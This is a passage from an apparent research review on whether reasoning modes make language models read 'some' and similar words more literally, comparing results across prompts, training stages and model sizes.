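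The human evidence is mixed. Some studies found no delay when the context made the stronger alternative obvious. Children accept "Some elephants are mammals" far more often than adults do, which fits the effort account. But on a three-point scale they give such sentences the middle value, so they seem to notice the problem and tolerate it.

If thinking tokens are a proxy for mental effort, the effort account predicts that more of them will produce more enrichment. The default account predicts that enrichment of words like "some" will fall as the model checks the literal meaning, while inferences that depend on context will stay the same or improve. Kou and colleagues settled on these predictions before the main runs.

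The effort prediction failed in most models. The default prediction did better and is consistent with the improvement on indirect answers and figurative language. But the planned test pooled "some", "or" and modal verbs such as "might", and in Qwen3-14B the pooled result rose by 0.5 points instead of falling.

I think the data count against a simple effort account of these models, but they don't establish the default account either. The default account requires the enriched reading to come first, yet Qwen3-8B chose it in only about 30% to 39% of its answers without thinking. On sentences like the one about elephants, it gave the literal answer 96.7% of the time without thinking, whereas 54% to 100% of adults reject such sentences, depending on the task. The rise after 128 tokens seems to fit the effort account better, at least at first.

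A Gricean listener should consider what the speaker knows, so varying that knowledge tests more directly whether thinking makes a model reason as Grice described. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios that varied whether the speaker had checked every case, and a panel of annotators agreed with the intended answer in all 24 scenarios they judged. With thinking, Qwen3-32B drew the inference only 4.2 points more often when the speaker had full knowledge than when the speaker did not. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 84.0 points at low effort and 62.5 at high effort, so more thinking made this model less sensitive to what the speaker knew.

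The content of the thinking matters as well as its length. Kou and colleagues began the reasoning with a fixed sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, and compared that sentence with two control sentences of the same length.

| First sentence of the reasoning | Qwen3-8B, "some" enriched | Qwen3-32B, "some" enriched |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary thinking) | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| Reason carefully, step by step | 2.6% | 10.3% |
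| Check what the words strictly entail | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Consider what the speaker intends | 12.8% | 29.5% |
| Thinking off | 29.5% | 65.4% |

The opening sentence about intentions recovered more of the loss than the controls did, but less than half of it. Qwen3.5-9B, however, recovered all of it, going from 1.3% to 44.9%, compared with 39.7% without thinking. If the loss depended on the amount of computation, one opening sentence should not make that much difference. It seems more likely that these models have learned to use their thinking to check whether a conclusion strictly follows, even when the question is about a speaker.

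These results don't settle the dispute about people, because a longer reasoning text is not the same as human effort. A memory load also makes people more literal, but it had no consistent effect on the models. When Kou and colleagues put 2,048 words of unrelated text before the items, with thinking off, Qwen3-8B became more literal and Qwen3-14B became less literal.

### Reasoning about unfinished events

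*From Imperfective Paradox to Moorean Absurdity* (Jhang, November 2026) tests a similar effect with different sentences, using 16,640 prompts on Qwen3-8B. Part of the study concerns sentences about events in progress. In my own example, "Ana was walking in the park" entails that Ana walked in the park, but "Ana was building a shed" does not entail that she built one. The model answered True, False or Unknown.

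| Sentence type | Correct answer | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity ("was walking") | True | 100% | 8.75% |
| Event with an end point ("was building a shed") | Unknown | 16.25% | 100% |

With the reasoning prompt in Jhang's experiment, the model correctly answered Unknown for all of the non-activity events, but it also wrongly gave that answer for 73 of the 80 activities. As in Kou and colleagues' result, it withheld a conclusion that it had accepted when it answered at once. But the conclusion about walking is an entailment, which a strictly literal reader would have accepted, so the model had become too cautious rather than more literal. This caution may also explain part of the shift on "some", although a general reluctance to draw conclusions wouldn't explain why the models got better at indirect answers.

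Jhang also tested sentences of the form "p, but I don't believe that p", which the philosopher G. E. Moore found absurd although both halves can be true. They can make sense if the halves rely on different standards, for example when an official record says one thing and the speaker's own observations another. After reasoning, the model rejected all 80 sentences that left the two standards unstated. It accepted 69 of the 80 that spelled them out. With the direct prompt, the model had answered Unknown to 67 of the sentences with unstated standards, so reasoning changed those answers to rejections. Reasoning also moved answers from Unknown to rejection for sentences with no second standard, where rejection is correct.

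Jhang's results agree only partly with those of Kou and colleagues. Jhang changed the prompt instead of using the thinking switch, and included no scalar implicatures. In a later experiment, Jhang tested other models on 20 items each, and the effect on activities varied among them. With reasoning, the average probability of True fell from 0.89 to 0.05 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.90 to 0.50 for Nemotron 30B, while Gemma 31B accepted every activity. Jhang proposes that premature commitment to one standard causes the effect, but acknowledges that this is still a hypothesis.

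### Where the literal reading appears in training

Some developers publish a model as it stood after each stage of training. After base training, the model is fine-tuned on example answers, which for reasoning models include worked-out thinking. Next come preference tuning on pairs of better and worse replies, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for answers that pass a program's check. Kou and colleagues scored these versions on answers given without any thinking, using a prompt with four worked examples. The table gives the share of enriched readings of "some".

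| Model line | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-tuned | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-Think 7B | 75.6% | 39.7% | 53.8% | 32.1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 43.6% | 42.3% | 37.2% | 24.4% |
| Tülu-3 8B | Not tested | 46.2% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

They had predicted that reinforcement learning would cause the literal reading, because it rewards strict correctness. Neither of the two model lines they highlight supports this. In OLMo-3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the large fall came with fine-tuning on thinking texts. In Tülu-3, from the same institute, it came with preference tuning, and reinforcement learning changed nothing.

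The table only partly fits this summary. OLMo-3 recovered 14 points with preference tuning and then lost 22 during reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning seems to have contributed to the decline too. In OLMo-2, the largest fall came at reinforcement learning, as predicted. The table has no score for Tülu-3 before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning had already made it more literal. The fine-tuned Tülu-3 was already at 5.1% on "or", so preference tuning could not lower that score much further.

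Other training runs raised the rate of enriched readings or barely changed it. When the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the OLMo-3 base model, without the thinking texts, the rate stayed at 78.2% with mathematical rewards and rose to 94.9% with a mixture of rewards. DeepSeek fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 7B on reasoning texts from its R1 model, which raised the rate from 41.0% to 85.9%, whereas the same kind of training had nearly halved it in OLMo-3. Two other versions of Qwen2.5, trained directly with reinforcement learning, hardly changed on "some".

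So no training stage always produces the literal reading. The content of the training texts probably matters more than the type of training, but these comparisons can't show this, because the model lines also differ in data, reward size and other ways. The small item sets also add noise. With 26 to 33 items per word, one item changes the score by three to four percentage points, which is about the size of OLMo-2's drop at preference tuning.

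Training can also make a model's readings less literal. PragReST-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to avoid literal readings. With complete thinking, it read "some" as "not all" in 19.2% of answers, while the ordinary Qwen3-8B never did. PragReST-8B also kept its accuracy on indirect answers.

Thinking has less room to reduce enriched readings in a model that already tends to read literally. In OLMo-3, thinking lowered the rate of enriched readings by 32.1 points after preference tuning but by only 2.6 after reinforcement learning, when the rate without thinking was already lower. A small effect can therefore mean either that thinking does little to shift a model's readings or that training has already shifted them. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to report the rate without thinking alongside the change.

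### Size across studies

Several studies have asked whether larger models draw these inferences more reliably. Their answers conflict.

| Study | Families and sizes (parameters) | Measure | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and Trott | Korean models, 125 million to 12.8 billion; GPT-3, 175 billion | Surprisal of a withdrawal after nun and lul | Only GPT-3 showed the expected pattern; no trend below it |
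| *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* | Flan-T5 Small, Base and Large; Qwen2, 0.5 to 7 billion | Share of enriched readings | Up in Flan-T5 with prompts; inconsistent in Qwen2 |
| Kim and Misra | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion; Llama 3, 8 billion | Preference for responses to the main point | None |
| Scivetti and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million and 12 billion, among others | Change in surprisal after "let alone" | Up |
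| Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues | Llama 3, 3 to 70 billion; Qwen 2.5, 3 to 72 billion; Gemma 3, 4 to 27 billion; Qwen 3, 0.6 to 32 billion | Drawing an inference and then lowering belief in it | Mostly up in Llama and Qwen 2.5; down in Gemma 3 on natural conversation; uneven in Qwen 3 |
| Kou and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 to 32 billion; OLMo-3, 7 and 32 billion; gpt-oss, 20 and 120 billion | Change in enriched readings with thinking | No consistent direction |

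The measures differ too much to draw a single conclusion from the last column. Scivetti and colleagues tested whether a model has learned what an expression conveys, and more parameters plausibly help with that. Kou and colleagues measured which of two permissible readings a model prefers, and there is no reason a larger model should prefer either one.

Models of different sizes within a single study usually differ in other ways too. Shin and Trott's largest model, GPT-3, also differed from the others in its training languages, its training on human feedback and the way they obtained its probabilities. They computed the five smaller models' log probabilities from raw scores but got GPT-3's directly from OpenAI's interface. The two methods could have produced different errors, which might explain why the smaller models' average surprisals were impossibly high and GPT-3's was not. GPT-3's success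 may have had nothing to do with its size.

Instruction tuning causes a similar problem. All the models in Cho's study and in Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' study were instruction-tuned, so a difference between sizes in either study could come from how well the tuning worked at each size. Kim and Misra avoided this by testing every size with and without tuning, and found that tuning helped in only one of their two experiments. Cho's two model families also differ in design. Flan-T5 reads the prompt with one network and writes the answer with another, while Qwen2 uses a single network for both, so a contrast between the families may have little to do with size.

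Studies usually measure closed models by a different method, such as the ten sampled answers behind the GPT scores on ImplicatureX. Kou and colleagues could turn thinking off in Qwen3, but Gemini 2.5 Pro always thinks for at least 128 tokens, and the lowest setting of gpt-oss is low effort. For models with no switch, they forced an empty thinking block, which those models had not been trained on. "Without thinking" therefore means something different in each group, and the size of the thinking effect depends on which condition is used. In Qwen3-8B, the fall on "some" was 28.2 points with the model's own switch and 39.7 points with a forced empty block.

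The Qwen3 models differ in training method as well as size. Alibaba trained the versions up to 14 billion parameters partly by having them imitate larger models, and put the 32-billion version through its full sequence of reinforcement learning. The fall on "some" was 21.8 points at 14 billion and 51.3 at 32 billion, and either size or training method could explain the difference. Kou and colleagues therefore added two pairs of models, each with the same training method at both sizes. In OLMo-3, the change was not significant at 7 billion parameters, and the fall was 11.5 points at 32 billion. In gpt-oss, the fall was 30.8 points at 20 billion, and the 6.4-point fall at 120 billion was not significant.
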